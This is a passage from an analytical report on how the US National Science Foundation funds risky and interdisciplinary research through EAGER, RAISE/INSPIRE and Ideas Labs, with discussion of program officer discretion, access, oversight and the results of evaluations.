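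The benefit for new ideas is less certain. EAGER removes the skeptical reviewer who can block an unusual proposal, but it leaves the decision largely to one program officer, who may be just as skeptical. An idea that would have divided a panel will also divide program officers. If one in four would back the entomologist's cables, she has a 25% chance with the first one she contacts. If she knows three suitable program officers and can try each in turn, her chance rises to 58%, assuming they decide independently. So EAGER may be more open to strange ideas than a panel is, especially when they come from people who know several suitable program officers.

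The program officer's role is the main reason to worry about unequal access to EAGER awards. Texas A&M International University's guide, *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) at NSF*, tells researchers that the program officer decides on internal review alone and stresses the connection with that person. A researcher who has served on NSF panels, or whose department includes a former program officer, already has such a connection, while someone at a small college who has never held a grant has to write to a program officer they don't know.

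However, the same guide recommends EAGER as a stepping stone for early-career researchers, and this advice has some merit. Ordinary reviewers assess a researcher's qualifications on paper, which puts people with short records at a disadvantage. A program officer who talks to a newcomer for half an hour may find that she knows what she is doing. The requirement for a concept outline should also help, because it gives people without contacts a standard way to present an idea. NSF could check this by publishing how many outlines it receives and how many come from people or institutions new to the agency.

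Favoritism is a related worry. The program officer who encourages an idea, and perhaps helps to shape it, later judges the proposal. Even an honest officer may be biased, because people tend to like projects they had a hand in, and an EAGER file need not contain any outside opinion that would challenge them. The problem is hard to fix because SGER's most fruitful projects came out of such conversations between officers and researchers. A rule that kept them apart would remove much of what makes EAGER work.

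NSF has some checks besides the division director's approval. Outside experts known as a Committee of Visitors examine each major program about every four to five years. They spend one to three days at NSF, look at how staff reviewed proposals and reached decisions, and consider whether the program has a reasonable balance of high-risk and innovative projects. NSF publishes their reports and its responses.

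These committees can probably spot a program that gives EAGERs to the same few laboratories, but they are a weak check on individual awards. A two-year project may be long over before a committee arrives, and a few days are not enough to study dozens of small grants within a large program. Committees are also unlikely to learn much about the people whom program officers discouraged by phone, because those calls leave no record to examine. If a program officer were unfair, it would mostly show in those calls rather than in the funded proposals.

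There is also little information about EAGER's results. The merit review reports cover applications, awards and spending, but not what the researchers found. NSF's list of evaluations and studies covers its chemistry centers, its undergraduate research program and its support for states that receive little research funding, but not EAGER. NSF has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on high-risk research through EAGER and should be able to report roughly how often that research succeeded.

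Still, the danger is limited. EAGERs made up 1.2% of NSF's spending in fiscal 2016, and a bad one wastes a few hundred thousand dollars at most. NSF sent about 98% of the proposals it evaluated in fiscal 2021 to outside reviewers. Letting program officers make some grants of this size on their own seems reasonable, but there seems to be much less reason to tell the public so little about whom they turn away and what the grants achieve.

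Lang proposes appointing program managers whose only job is to give out small, fast grants. With a separate budget, these managers would not have to choose between speculative ideas and excellent ordinary proposals. EAGER inherited that problem from SGER and still has it. In fiscal 2021, NSF declined nearly 1,500 proposals, worth $1.7 billion, that were rated at least as high as the average funded proposal. But Lang's managers would also have even more personal control over who gets funded, which would make the questions about access and accountability more pressing.

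### Fewer staff and more oversight

An EAGER award depends on a program officer having time to discuss an idea that may come to nothing. NSF's staff losses and backlog have left program officers with less time for these discussions. NSF must eventually decide on submitted proposals, but a busy program officer can indefinitely put off answering an email about a speculative idea.

Partway through fiscal 2026, the Association of American Universities reported that NSF had made 2,179 grants since the fiscal year began, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in fiscal 2021 to 2024. The counts came from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants. They don't separate EAGERs from other awards, so they don't show whether EAGERs fell more or less than the rest.

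There is an argument that they fared better. Almeida (2026), in *NSF Quietly Raised RAPID To $300,000 And EAGER To $400,000*, contends that EAGER and RAPID have become a "backup pipeline" for stalled ordinary proposals. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells help with grant applications, which has an interest in telling customers about promising routes. The logic is still reasonable, because an award that needs no panel is attractive when panels are hard to convene and money has to go out before the fiscal year ends, and a higher limit makes it more so. But the rules bar using EAGER for work that suits an ordinary proposal, and a stalled proposal with solid preliminary data is close to the opposite of what EAGER is for. If program officers bend the rule, the number of EAGERs could rise while the amount of exploratory research falls.

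Staff losses also affect the quality of the decisions. A program officer who doesn't know a subject well can rely on outside experts in ordinary review, but in internal review NSF's own staff have to supply the expertise, and every departure removes some of it. Many program officers are "rotators", scientists on loan from universities for a few years, who are especially likely to know what is new in their fields. A program officer who inherits three colleagues' portfolios will know less about each, and may either refuse unfamiliar ideas or send them out for review, which gives up much of the advantage of deciding internally.

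Reorganization also causes practical problems. The entomologist first had to work out whom to contact, which is hard even when NSF's structure is stable and harder when programs merge and staff move. Reorganization also weakens the informal understanding these grants depend on. A program officer who encouraged an idea in March may have left by the time the proposal arrives in June, and the successor has no obligation to support it. Researchers with friends at NSF will find out who has taken over sooner than everyone else.

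Executive Order 14332 adds political review to federal grantmaking by requiring senior appointees to check that discretionary grants fit the administration's priorities. At NSF, the Chief Science Officer does this through final approval of awards, presumably including EAGERs. Program officers who tell a researcher that an idea looks fundable can therefore be less sure than before that they can deliver the award. If they expect an objection, they may not invite the proposal at all, and no one outside NSF would see that happen.

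EAGERs seem particularly exposed to challenges from appointees. When an appointee questions an ordinary grant, the program officer can point to favorable reviews from outside experts. An EAGER may have only the program officer's opinion behind it, and the project may sound peculiar because EAGERs are meant for unconventional ideas. FASEB's principle that peer review should be the primary basis for awards does not protect a grant that never went through external peer review. An appointee who wanted to promote a favored subject could also meet less resistance if the awards needed only internal review.

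Since the December 2025 changes to merit review, the ordinary route has become more like EAGER, so program officers have less reason to use a special instrument to fund unusual ideas. EAGER still requires a shorter proposal and tells researchers early whether an idea is worth writing up. A researcher with no data will probably still be better off with EAGER, but one with a few preliminary results might now do as well with a regular proposal, which can bring a larger grant.

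Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, reports that NSF plans to rename the guide the Guidance on Financial Assistance and reorganize its 26 chapters by topic. Many of the changes are meant to prepare for new government-wide grant regulations, and others carry out executive orders.

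## RAISE and its predecessor INSPIRE

An EAGER needs the support of one program officer, but a RAISE award needs at least two because it funds work that no single NSF program covers. RAISE awards are also larger, at up to $1 million over five years. RAISE inherited most of its terms from INSPIRE (Integrated NSF Support Promoting Interdisciplinary Research and Education), which made its first awards in fiscal 2012. Most of the evidence about this kind of award comes from INSPIRE.

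### Proposals that fall between programs

Suppose a mathematician wants to improve epidemic models. In a simple model, the number of people each patient infects is the patient's daily contacts, times the chance that a contact passes on the disease, times the number of days the patient stays infectious. With ten contacts a day, a 5% chance and five days, each patient infects 2.5 others and the epidemic grows. But people who hear that cases are rising tend to stay at home. If they cut their contacts to four a day, each patient infects one other person and the epidemic stops growing. When people relax, it may start growing again. To predict this, the mathematician needs a psychologist who can measure how people change their contacts in response to news about the disease.

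Reviewers in mathematics might find the equations routine, and reviewers in social science might find the psychology thin. Neither group is well placed to judge the new part, which is the link between the equations and the psychology. Each program officer may also think the other program should pay.

NSF ordinarily sends a proposal that spans two programs to panels in both and splits the cost. Having to satisfy two panels does not seem to have hurt proposals, according to figures in NSF (2016), the merit review report for fiscal 2015. For most of the preceding decade, the success rate for proposals that went to more than one panel was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than for those that went to one. In fiscal 2015 the two rates were about the same.

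This doesn't show that panels treat interdisciplinary work well. Program officers choose which proposals to send to a second panel, and they may choose the ones they already like. Two programs can also afford half a grant each more easily than one can afford a whole grant. Only 1.2% of the proposals that went to panels in fiscal 2015 were sent to a second one, down from 2.7% in fiscal 2006. Most multidisciplinary proposals go to a single panel, and NSF can't say how they fare because it doesn't ask applicants to identify them.

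NSF divisions share the cost of awards much more often than they share the review of proposals. In fiscal 2015, 1,125 research awards, or about one in eight, had money from more than one division, and 688 of those drew on more than one directorate. Program officers in different fields can evidently agree to fund projects together, so INSPIRE makes most sense as a route for proposals that were both interdisciplinary and too unusual to do well with reviewers.

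### INSPIRE and the CREATIV awards

NSF's director, Subra Suresh, introduced INSPIRE with the agency's budget request for fiscal 2012. He wanted program officers to try new review methods and find discoveries that might be "hidden from or circumvented by traditional means". The first awards, called CREATIV (Creative Research Awards for Transformative Interdisciplinary Ventures), began in November 2011. They provided up to $1 million, lasted up to five years and required only internal review.

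According to its budget request for fiscal 2013, NSF planned to fund about 30 of these awards in the first year with $12.35 million from a central account, matched by the directorates. If the match was dollar for dollar, that is roughly $820,000 per award. NSF actually made 40 awards worth about $30.7 million, an average of $768,000 each.

The central account reduced the amount a program officer had to commit to a project. If two programs split an $800,000 project evenly, each pays $400,000, perhaps as much as an ordinary grant. If a central account covers half, each pays $200,000. SGER and EAGER never had central funding of this kind.

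In its call for proposals for fiscal 2013, NSF renamed CREATIV "Track 1" and added two types of larger award. NSF expected to spend $63 million on 45 to 60 awards in all.

| Award | Maximum | Support required within NSF | Review | Awards planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | $800,000 with two co-funding programs; $1 million with three or more | At least two intellectually distinct divisions or programs | Internal | 30 to 40 |
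| Track 2 | $3 million | At least three, from research communities with no established history of working together | Internal and external | 10 to 15 |
| Director's INSPIRE Award | $1.5 million, for a single investigator | Nomination by program officers from at least two | Internal and external | 3 to 7 |

The Track 1 rules rewarded breadth by raising the funding ceiling by $200,000 for a third program. They also excluded projects that mostly belonged to one discipline, continued an established line of research, or were likely, in program officers' judgment, to get a fair evaluation from outside reviewers.

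Applicants first sent a letter of intent naming at least two program officers who might be interested. NSF told them to name working program officers rather than senior managers. The letter could include about two pages of text, plus several more on an optional form, and researchers could lead only one inquiry a year. For Track 1, letters were due on March 29, invitations went out on April 29, and full proposals were due on May 29. On its archived INSPIRE page, NSF stressed that it was in researchers' interest to name the most appropriate officers, and suggested searching its website by keyword to find suitable programs. Applicants therefore had to work out which parts of NSF might be interested in their idea, though they were probably the people least able to tell.

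NSF expected INSPIRE's funding to grow substantially and level off in fiscal 2016, but the program seems to have shrunk instead. By fiscal 2015, NSF had dropped the separate tracks and kept size limits similar to Track 1's. It made 25 INSPIRE awards that year, fewer than it had planned for Track 1 alone in 2013, and declined two proposals, one left over from 2013. The 93% success rate is misleading for the same reason as EAGER's.

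The archived page gives no reason for INSPIRE's closure. The most likely explanation is that NSF moved the part it wanted to keep into its standing rules. NSF's 2018 guide already listed RAISE as a proposal type, and the current RAISE terms closely resemble those of Track 1. If this explanation is right, NSF kept the internally reviewed awards and gave up the larger ones, which had used outside reviewers.

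### An evaluation of what INSPIRE selected

NSF hired the research firm Abt Associates to find out whether INSPIRE was choosing the kind of project it was meant to. The study's director presented its design and main results at a policy conference in *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* (Bobronnikov, 2017). The public summary is short, and NSF's list of its evaluations includes nothing on INSPIRE or RAISE by Abt, the Science and Technology Policy Institute or anyone else.

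Abt compared INSPIRE grant holders with similar researchers who had won grants from NSF's other interdisciplinary programs or co-funded awards from its core programs. Having a comparison group makes this a better design than the SGER evaluation, which had none. Abt prepared brief summaries of 50 funded proposals from the two groups and asked outside experts to score them. At least one expert scored each summary without knowing which group it came from.

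The experts rated the INSPIRE projects significantly higher for risk and originality. They gave the two groups similar scores for interdisciplinarity.

Fifty summaries is a small sample, so the differences in risk and originality must have been fairly large to show up. If Abt split the summaries evenly and used the conventional 5% threshold, the average scores had to differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. On a five-point scale where scores typically vary by about one point, that is more than half a point. The result on interdisciplinarity is weaker evidence, because the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Abt also picked the comparison group from grants that already crossed disciplines, which made a difference harder to find.

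NSF created INSPIRE mainly to get past barriers between disciplines, but its projects differed from NSF's other interdisciplinary grants in how risky they were. Together with the figures on multi-panel review and co-funding, this suggests that NSF could already fund interdisciplinary work reasonably well through outside review, as long as the work was not too unconventional.

The way applicants described their projects could have exaggerated the difference in risk. INSPIRE applicants had every reason to emphasize boldness because they knew NSF wanted it, while applicants to ordinary programs had every reason to downplay it because they knew a panel would read their proposals. Hiding a project's origin from the experts does not remove this difference in tone if the summary preserves it. Relying on a single expert to score some summaries could also have exaggerated the difference, since those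 scores may reflect the expert's own judgment as much as the project's risk.

The study also can't separate the effects of program officers' choices from those of applicants' choices. Bobronnikov concludes that internal review was effective in selecting high-risk, high-reward projects. But if INSPIRE attracted riskier proposals than other programs did, officers could have picked at random and still funded a riskier set. Testing how well officers selected would require comparing funded proposals with rejected ones. NSF had planned to collect baseline data on unsuccessful CREATIV applicants, but the comparison Abt reported includes only people who won grants. Nor does the study establish that the projects were high-reward, because the experts judged plans rather than results and many of the five-year projects were still running.

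Abt also surveyed the grant holders, and most INSPIRE recipients said they had not tried to fund their idea through ordinary review, because they expected it to fail there. INSPIRE therefore seems to have attracted some of the bold ideas that the National Science Board thought researchers were keeping from NSF. The two groups had similar careers and publication records, so the difference probably did not arise only because INSPIRE attracted more adventurous scientists, although publication records are a poor measure of willingness to take risks.

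INSPIRE recipients rated their own proposals as more original, more likely to shift a paradigm, riskier and more interdisciplinary than the comparison group rated theirs, but the independent experts saw no clear difference in interdisciplinarity. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about evaluations that rely on researchers' opinions of their own work, as the SGER study largely did.

Abt Associates' questionnaire, *Transformative and Interdisciplinary Research*, also asked INSPIRE recipients whether they had held back even riskier ideas because they doubted NSF would fund them, and whether communicating with several program officers from different disciplines had caused problems. The answers would be especially helpful here, but Bobronnikov's summary doesn't include them. Even the full answers would have left out people who failed to persuade at least two program officers, and who would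 have had more to say about how hard that was.

### How a RAISE proposal works

The mathematician with the epidemic model would start by sending a concept outline to program officers in mathematics and social science, in the same way as for an EAGER. They would check it against three conditions, all of which it has to meet, according to NSF's guide:

- the advances lie largely outside any one program or discipline, so the project needs substantial money from more than one;
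- the research promises a transformational advance;
- the likely discoveries lie at a boundary between disciplines, where ordinary review might not recognize them.

The project has a decent case on the first and third conditions, but the second depends on what exactly it proposes. A plan to fit a standard model to better survey data would probably fail the second condition, because RAISE is not for work that continues established practices or that would fit another type of proposal. A plan to show that people's reactions follow a general law, which would let forecasters predict second waves, might pass.

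If the officers like the outline, each can email approval, or a single email can name at least two officers who considered it together. This rule is slightly looser than INSPIRE's, which required written authorization from "intellectually distinct" divisions or programs. But RAISE's first condition requires substantial funding from more than one program or discipline, so two officers from neighboring programs would have trouble justifying an award.

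The mathematician's university then submits a single proposal. If the psychologist works elsewhere, the second university must take part as a subrecipient and get its money through the first. The proposal follows NSF's ordinary format, so it can be nearly twice as long as an EAGER proposal, and it must explain why the project suits RAISE better than regular review. The applicant therefore has to predict that outside experts would misjudge the idea, and the officers have to assess that prediction without asking any experts. At this stage, the officers can't easily tell whether experts would reject an idea because it is ahead of its time or because it is wrong.

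NSF staff consider a proposal's interdisciplinary and transformative potential as part of its intellectual merit. An applicant who is turned down can't ask NSF to reconsider.

The $1 million limit includes indirect costs. At an overhead rate of 55%, a maximum award leaves about $645,000 for research, or $129,000 a year over five years, which is modest for two research groups. The limit is the same as CREATIV's in 2011, but US consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since then, so $1 million now buys about what $700,000 did in 2011.

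NSF does not renew RAISE awards. An EAGER project can apply for renewal through full external review, but after a RAISE award the researchers have to write a new proposal and find a program that will take it. Before the award, no program would fund the work. Five years of results may have changed that, especially if other people have started working on the same problem. If not, the researchers have better data but still no program to fund them.

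### A themed call

INSPIRE had no preferred topics. RAISE is open to unsolicited ideas too, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) guide also lets the agency invite RAISE proposals on a chosen subject through a Dear Colleague Letter, which announces interest in a theme without setting up a new program. One such letter, *Incorporating Human Behavior in Epidemiological Models (IHBEM)*, covered almost exactly the problem in the example above. It invited RAISE proposals that used research on behavior, economics and social dynamics to improve mathematical models of epidemics. NSF's mathematical sciences division was one of its sponsors.

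A letter like this removes much of the uncertainty for applicants, because the programs involved have already agreed that they share the subject. The mathematician doesn't have to guess who might be interested or persuade a skeptical officer that psychology matters to epidemics. Psychologists who have never dealt with the mathematics division can also see from the letter that they are welcome there.

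Themed calls help only researchers whose ideas fit a gap that NSF has already noticed. By the time several divisions have agreed on a theme and published a notice, the combination is no longer very surprising. For example, the value of including behavior in epidemic models was already clear after COVID-19. Themed calls are probably a good way to build up a field that has a few pioneers but no program of its own, though they do much less for the pioneers themselves, who have to use the open route.

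The titles of RAISE awards begin with "RAISE:", so it should be easy to count the awards in NSF's public database and compare those from themed calls with the rest.

### Whether two program officers are better than one

Requiring a second officer adds expertise that the first may lack. An officer in social science, for example, can judge a plan to measure fear of infection more easily than one in mathematics can. A second officer also provides some protection against favoritism and misplaced enthusiasm. More money is at stake as well, since the largest RAISE award is two and a half times the largest EAGER award.

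But every extra approval gives someone else a chance to say no. If one in four program officers would back an idea and they decide independently, a researcher who needs an officer in each of two fields, and knows one in each, has a 6% chance. Knowing three in each field raises the chance to 33%, more than five times as high. For the entomologist's EAGER, knowing three officers instead of one only a little more than doubled the chance. So the requirement could widen the advantage of well-connected researchers, and interdisciplinary newcomers are especially unlikely to have contacts in both fields.

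In practice officers don't decide independently. An officer who likes an idea can call a colleague and argue for it, while two panels that meet separately can't confer. This could make RAISE considerably more likely to fund new combinations than the calculation implies. It could also weaken the check on quality if the mathematics and psychology officers rely on each other's expertise and nobody looks closely at the link between the mathematics and the psychology.

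Every INSPIRE award needed support from at least two parts of NSF, yet the experts in Abt's study still found the projects riskier than comparable grants. This suggests that the requirement did not bring back all the caution of ordinary review. However, the study can't show how many riskier ideas went unfunded because the second officer said no.

Funding may be a bigger obstacle to RAISE awards than the number of approvals. Program officers share the cost of more than a thousand ordinary awards a year, but they usually have outside reviews to justify the expense. For RAISE, they must spend part of their budgets on an idea from another field, relying on each other's judgment. INSPIRE eased this burden by matching program funds from a central account, and it made more awards in its first year than NSF had planned. The RAISE rules mention no equivalent. Restoring a central match seems better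 than dropping the second officer's approval, because officers would give up less of their budgets and proposals would still benefit from both officers' expertise.

RAISE awards may need further approval in the future. The draft of NSF's new rulebook requires an "NSF leadership official" to approve each award recommendation, according to comments by University of California (2026). The university objects that the draft does not define this official or specify whether the step is the existing division sign-off or an added policy screen. RAISE awards would be as exposed to a new screen as EAGERs.

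A regular proposal may now be a better choice than RAISE for an idea that at least one expert would understand. Two interested program officers can now co-fund a regular proposal with a single outside review. The grant has no general $1 million limit, and the researchers can apply to renew it.

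## Ideas Labs and the British sandpits they came from

EAGER and RAISE are for researchers who already have an idea and need someone at NSF to back it. For an Ideas Lab, NSF chooses a problem first. It then gathers up to about 30 people from different fields for several days, asks them to invent projects, and invites the most promising teams to submit full proposals.

NSF sets money aside for these projects at the start, which eases the competition with ordinary proposals that held back SGER and still affects EAGER. This still leaves less money for ordinary proposals, but NSF makes that choice before anyone knows whose proposals will be affected.

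### From British sandpits to joint events

The Ideas Lab format comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder in the UK, which calls its workshops sandpits. Sandpits were the first part of a program that EPSRC's *IDEAS Factory* page dates to 2004. *Randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (2023) dates the format to 2003 and credits it jointly to EPSRC and KnowInnovation, a company that runs creative workshops.

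A sandpit lasts five days and has 20 to 30 participants, according to EPSRC's *Sandpits*. EPSRC appoints a director from a university or business, and preparations begin about six months ahead with choosing mentors and advertising for participants. Companies, charities or government officials who deal with the problem the sandpit addresses may come to explain it. In *EPSRC Digital Personhood sandpit week*, Hall (2012) describes being one of four mentors at a sandpit that could award up to £5 million.

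The director and mentors can't receive the money, so they can referee without a financial stake. EPSRC (2021) also expects the participants to help make "hard decisions" about which ideas should have priority and how to divide the funding. In ordinary peer review, by contrast, funders try to keep applicants from judging their competitors.

NSF first tried the format with EPSRC, in a sandpit on synthetic biology, which builds biological components or whole cells from manufactured parts. In a letter to researchers, NSF (2008) described the sandpit as a way to find "more risk-accepting" projects. Four NSF directorates took part, and two NSF program directors helped lead the event. Applicants sent a two-page form, and the directors, the mentors and an occupational psychologist chose the participants. They met at a conference center in Virginia from March 30 to April 3, 2009, according to eCALS's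 *Respond by Jan. 15 to participate in workshop*. The resulting collaboration received about £6 million.

The second joint event, in September 2010, was on photosynthesis, and this time the organizers called it an Ideas Lab. NSF's partner was another British funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). SCI's *Boosting photosynthesis* recounts that scientists from widely different fields met at Asilomar in California, with facilitators to push them toward unfamiliar ideas. By 2017, NSF's proposal guide had a section on Ideas Labs.

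### From call to award

NSF's *Ideas Lab* call for a 2017 workshop on quantum computing describes the procedure in detail. NSF's divisions for physics, computing and electrical engineering wanted a quantum computer that could outperform ordinary computers. They expected to make one or two awards totaling $5 million to $15 million over five years.

Researchers had to apply alone, without a team, a budget or a research plan. The first of the two pages covered their background and relevant expertise. The second had four questions, with up to 150 words for each answer, and NSF told applicants that these had nothing to do with their research record. It asked about:

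- their experience of working in teams;
- their ability to explain their research to non-experts;
- a time when they had done creative work among strangers, outside their own specialty;
- what they would gain from taking part.

Under the current guide, a selection panel of experts advises NSF on whom to invite. Unsuccessful applicants receive a summary of the panel's discussion but no individual reviews.

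Participants in the quantum Ideas Lab met at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico from August 28 to September 1, 2017. NSF planned for them to start by defining the problem and agreeing on vocabulary, since a physicist and a software engineer may use the same word differently. They would then form groups, propose solutions and turn the better ones into research projects. At Ideas Labs, professional facilitators usually run the sessions and the director helps define the topics. The mentors at Santa Fe were to join the discussions and act as reviewers.

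Review takes place during the event, a practice NSF calls real-time peer review. Participants and expert panelists typically comment anonymously on each idea several times as it develops. A team that hears on Tuesday that its device would overheat can redesign it by Thursday, whereas in ordinary review it might wait six months for that comment and receive it with a rejection.

At the end, the panel writes a consensus report on every project idea. Program officers then have seven to fourteen days to decide which teams to invite to submit full proposals, and they can invite all of them or none. Invited teams normally have two months to write their proposals, although the quantum teams had until November 30, about three months after the workshop. Each proposal has to follow the outline the team presented at the event, and reviewers check that it does.

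NSF announced the winning quantum project in August 2018, more than 13 months after applications were due. An Ideas Lab is therefore much slower than an EAGER, and probably slower than an ordinary proposal.

### What outside experts decide

| Step | Part played by outside experts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | No formal role in the guide | NSF |
| Participants | Selection panel advises | NSF |
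| Project ideas | Ideas Lab panel writes a consensus report | Program officers, with the division director's agreement |
| Full proposals | Ideas Lab panelists review; NSF may add other outside reviewers | NSF |
| Renewal | Full external review | NSF |

In an Ideas Lab, outside experts formally only advise, as in ordinary review, but they do so at more points than on an ordinary proposal and at far more than on an EAGER. The format also changes when they see an idea and what they know about the people behind it.

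Panelists who spend days suggesting improvements to a project may also become attached to it, just as a program officer may to an EAGER. NSF removes the financial conflict of interest by barring panelists from receiving research money through the lab or collaborating on it in any other way. But the same people then review the full proposal, and NSF adds other outside reviewers only "as appropriate". A project could therefore win several million dollars after being judged only by people who were at the workshop. Requiring one reviewer who wasn't there would be a sensible precaution, and that person could read the proposal in a day or so.

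### What the quantum lab produced

The winning project was STAQ (Software-Tailored Architecture for Quantum co-design), led by Kenneth Brown and Jungsang Kim of Duke University. It received $15 million, the most NSF had planned to spend, and involved seven universities. NSF had never funded a larger quantum computing project, according to the Duke Chronicle (2018).

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The STAQ team makes its qubits from individual charged atoms, or ions, which it holds in place with electromagnetic fields. Experimenters, theorists and computer architects designed the hardware and software together so that the programs would suit the machine.

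At the start, Brown told the University of Chicago that there was a "really clear path" to two or three dozen qubits working together. He said a challenging calculation would need at least twice as many, and that getting there in five years would be hard. Six years later the team could control a chain of 23 qubits and still planned to pass 50, according to Duke Chronicle's *Duke Quantum Center researchers win $1 million grant* (2024). The project had therefore roughly reached the two dozen qubits Brown had expected, but not the number he said a challenging calculation would need.

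The difference matters because classical computers can simulate small quantum ones. The simplest method stores one number for every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Simulating 23 qubits this way takes about 8.4 million numbers, or some 130 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop, while simulating 50 qubits takes about 18 million gigabytes. NSF had asked for a machine that could do more than classical computers, and a 23-qubit chain does not meet that requirement.

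NSF nevertheless gave STAQ another $17 million in 2024, to run through 2029. The award abstract lists 17 investigators at eight institutions. The project has also trained students, including 75 at a summer school, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *NSF Sponsored 'Software-Tailored Architectures for Quantum Co-Design' at Duke Draws 75 Students*. A successor project, which aims for 256 qubits, won $1 million for a pilot year. RQS's *Brown Leads NSF Initiative to Build a 256-qubit Computer* (2025) reports that it then won a further $4 million, which brings the total funding that resulted from the five-day workshop to about $37 million.

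It is less clear that STAQ needed an Ideas Lab. Kim had already co-founded IonQ, which was building computers from trapped ions. NSF's call required "fully-connected" qubits, meaning that any qubit can interact directly with any other, which is a known strength of trapped ions. Brown said the project let him work with well-known researchers in his field whom he had always wanted as collaborators. The workshop may have assembled a better team than would have formed otherwise, but it seems to have had less influence on the basic approach.

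### What the photosynthesis lab produced

The photosynthesis projects look more like what the format is supposed to produce. University of Glasgow's *Scientists aim to improve photosynthesis to increase food and fuel production* describes one in which researchers wanted to pass high-energy electrons that a bacterial cell would otherwise waste as heat to a neighboring cell engineered to make food or fuel. A plant scientist would be unlikely to propose this alone, since it requires wiring two kinds of cell together.

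The funders announced four projects, with $5.2 million from NSF for the American participants, but *Workshop Wrap-Up* (2013), a page for a meeting of the teams, lists five projects and eleven lead investigators in the US. The event also led to work outside the main awards. NSF used an EAGER to fund a related idea, on the protein shell of a structure that bacteria use to capture carbon dioxide, and BBSRC paid for several more projects in Britain.

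When the teams met in February 2013, about halfway through their grants, many had made significant progress and others had changed their plans. The organizers thought most of the researchers would never have worked together without the lab. NSF and BBSRC later renewed three of the projects, according to Technology Networks' *Harvesting Sunlight to Help Feed and Fuel the World*, which also noted that decades of effort to make photosynthesis more efficient had not yet produced a major breakthrough.

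Three renewals out of four or five is a good record for intentionally risky research. But a renewal shows only that the funders still found the work promising, which is a much lower standard than raising crop yields. These two labs are also among the better documented, and a lab that produced nothing would leave much less documentation.

### Evaluations of the format

*Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab* (2019) gathered feedback on a lab that NSF ran with NASA. Charles Liarakos, NSF's lead organizer, recalled asking participants at the end who would do it again and seeing a "forest of hands". This suggests that they enjoyed the week, but it is weak evidence of anything else, because they were answering in public, to an official of the agency whose money they hoped to win, and before anyone could know whether the projects would work.

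A more rigorous method is to choose participants by lottery, as the 2023 trial did with early-career medical researchers. The trial randomly assigned the top-ranked applicants either to an Innovation Lab, the medical research name for the format, or to their usual activities at home. Because chance determined who attended, the attendees were unlikely to have been more sociable or ambitious than the others to begin with. This is a fairer comparison than anything in the SGER or INSPIRE studies, and NSF could copy it whenever a lab has more good applicants than places.

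The trial measured participants' readiness to collaborate and their collaborative behavior, so it can't establish whether labs lead to bolder or better research. KnowInnovation, which helped invent the format, was a partner in the trial and had an interest in the outcome.

*Sandpits can develop cross-disciplinary projects* (Maxwell, Benneworth and Siefkes, 2018) examines how participants experience the events. It finds that organizers encourage people to think freely for days and remind them of the funder's restrictions only after exciting ideas have emerged. Its example is an Austrian sandpit on intelligent machines. The call emphasized interdisciplinary work and the human side of the subject, but the funder strictly applied its rule of funding only applied research, which might lead to a product. This effectively excluded humanities projects.

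They want funders to become as open-minded as the participants. An easier remedy is to state the restrictions at the start. NSF largely did this for the quantum lab, whose call specified the type of machine, the components and the budget. Applicants knew what to expect, but this level of detail also left participants less to discover at the workshop.

### Pressure, access and ownership

Some academics dislike the idea of sandpits. Times Higher Education quoted Professor Docherty of the University of Warwick, who doubted that interdisciplinary thinking "happens in a managed fashion" and found the word "sandpit" infantilizing. Another researcher said a friend had compared a sandpit to reality TV, with scholars fighting over the cash. That story is third-hand, but a fixed sum of money and a room full of competitors could plausibly produce such a scene.

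NSF's version should reduce the pressure somewhat. Program officers choose the projects after the workshop, so participants don't have to divide the money among themselves. Anonymous comments let a junior researcher criticize a famous one, although in a group of 30 it may be easy to guess who wrote what. But participants still comment on rival projects and have an incentive to be harsh.

Groups may also settle on ideas nobody objects to, because it is harder to recruit teammates for a strange proposal than for a sensible one, and participants have only a few days to do it. The panel's consensus report could also count against ideas that divide the experts. Program officers can invite such ideas anyway, but they have the same freedom in ordinary review. The format's advantage for risky work therefore probably comes more from the reserved money and the instruction to be bold than from the group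 discussion.

Attendance is a more practical problem, because applicants to the quantum lab had to commit to all five days in Santa Fe. NSF paid for travel, accommodation and meals, but participants had to cover incidental costs. A single parent, someone with a heavy teaching load or a person whose illness makes travel difficult might not apply. NSF requires the organizers of conferences it funds to plan how they will identify childcare for attendees, but the guide has no such requirement for Ideas Labs, though one would be easy to add.

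Organizers have tried other formats. EPSRC has run virtual sandpits, and NSF planned a three-day workshop for a recent lab on wireless networks. Both formats make it easier to take part but give strangers less time to learn each other's vocabulary.

Selecting for personality may exclude people too. In the University of Glasgow's *The Sandpit Experience*, a participant in a British event recalls that the application form asked mostly about "softer" skills and not about knowledge of a discipline. This helps people with short publication records. But NSF's quantum application favored people who "settle in easily in the company of strangers", and many original scientists do not. A confident writer can also claim to be creative and good in teams, and a selection panel can hardly check that from 150 words.

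Participants also have reason to worry about losing their ideas. In its quantum call, NSF discouraged people from bringing well-developed but unpublished work and expected everyone to keep what they heard confidential, but the call describes no way of enforcing this. A participant who suggests the key step on Monday could end up on a different team by Friday, with no claim to the grant. Losing a half-formed idea may matter less than the chance to improve it. Someone with a nearly finished idea would do better to send it to a program officer as an EAGER proposal.

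Finally, teams form in five days, which leaves members little time to find out whether their colleagues are reliable. The rule that proposals must match the workshop outline then discourages them from reconsidering their plans, but NSF allows substantive changes if the team consults a program officer and justifies them. STAQ's continuation and the three photosynthesis renewals suggest that hastily formed teams can last, at least when they have several years of funding.

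### Recent Ideas Labs

NSF has used the format for a wide range of subjects since 2021:

- NSF's *Dark Dimensions of the RNA Regulome* was about how RNA helps to regulate cells.
- A 2022 call on engineering for underwater science offered $8.2 million for five to eight awards.
- In September 2023, NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2023) call sought ways to build research capacity at historically Black colleges and universities.
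- A call on personalized learning for engineering students offered $3 million for up to three awards, according to HFES's *Funding Opportunity*.
- In 2024 NSF issued the call on wireless networks, which sought to reduce delays in sending data.
- NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2024) call on protein design, posted on February 21, 2024, appears to be the most recent.

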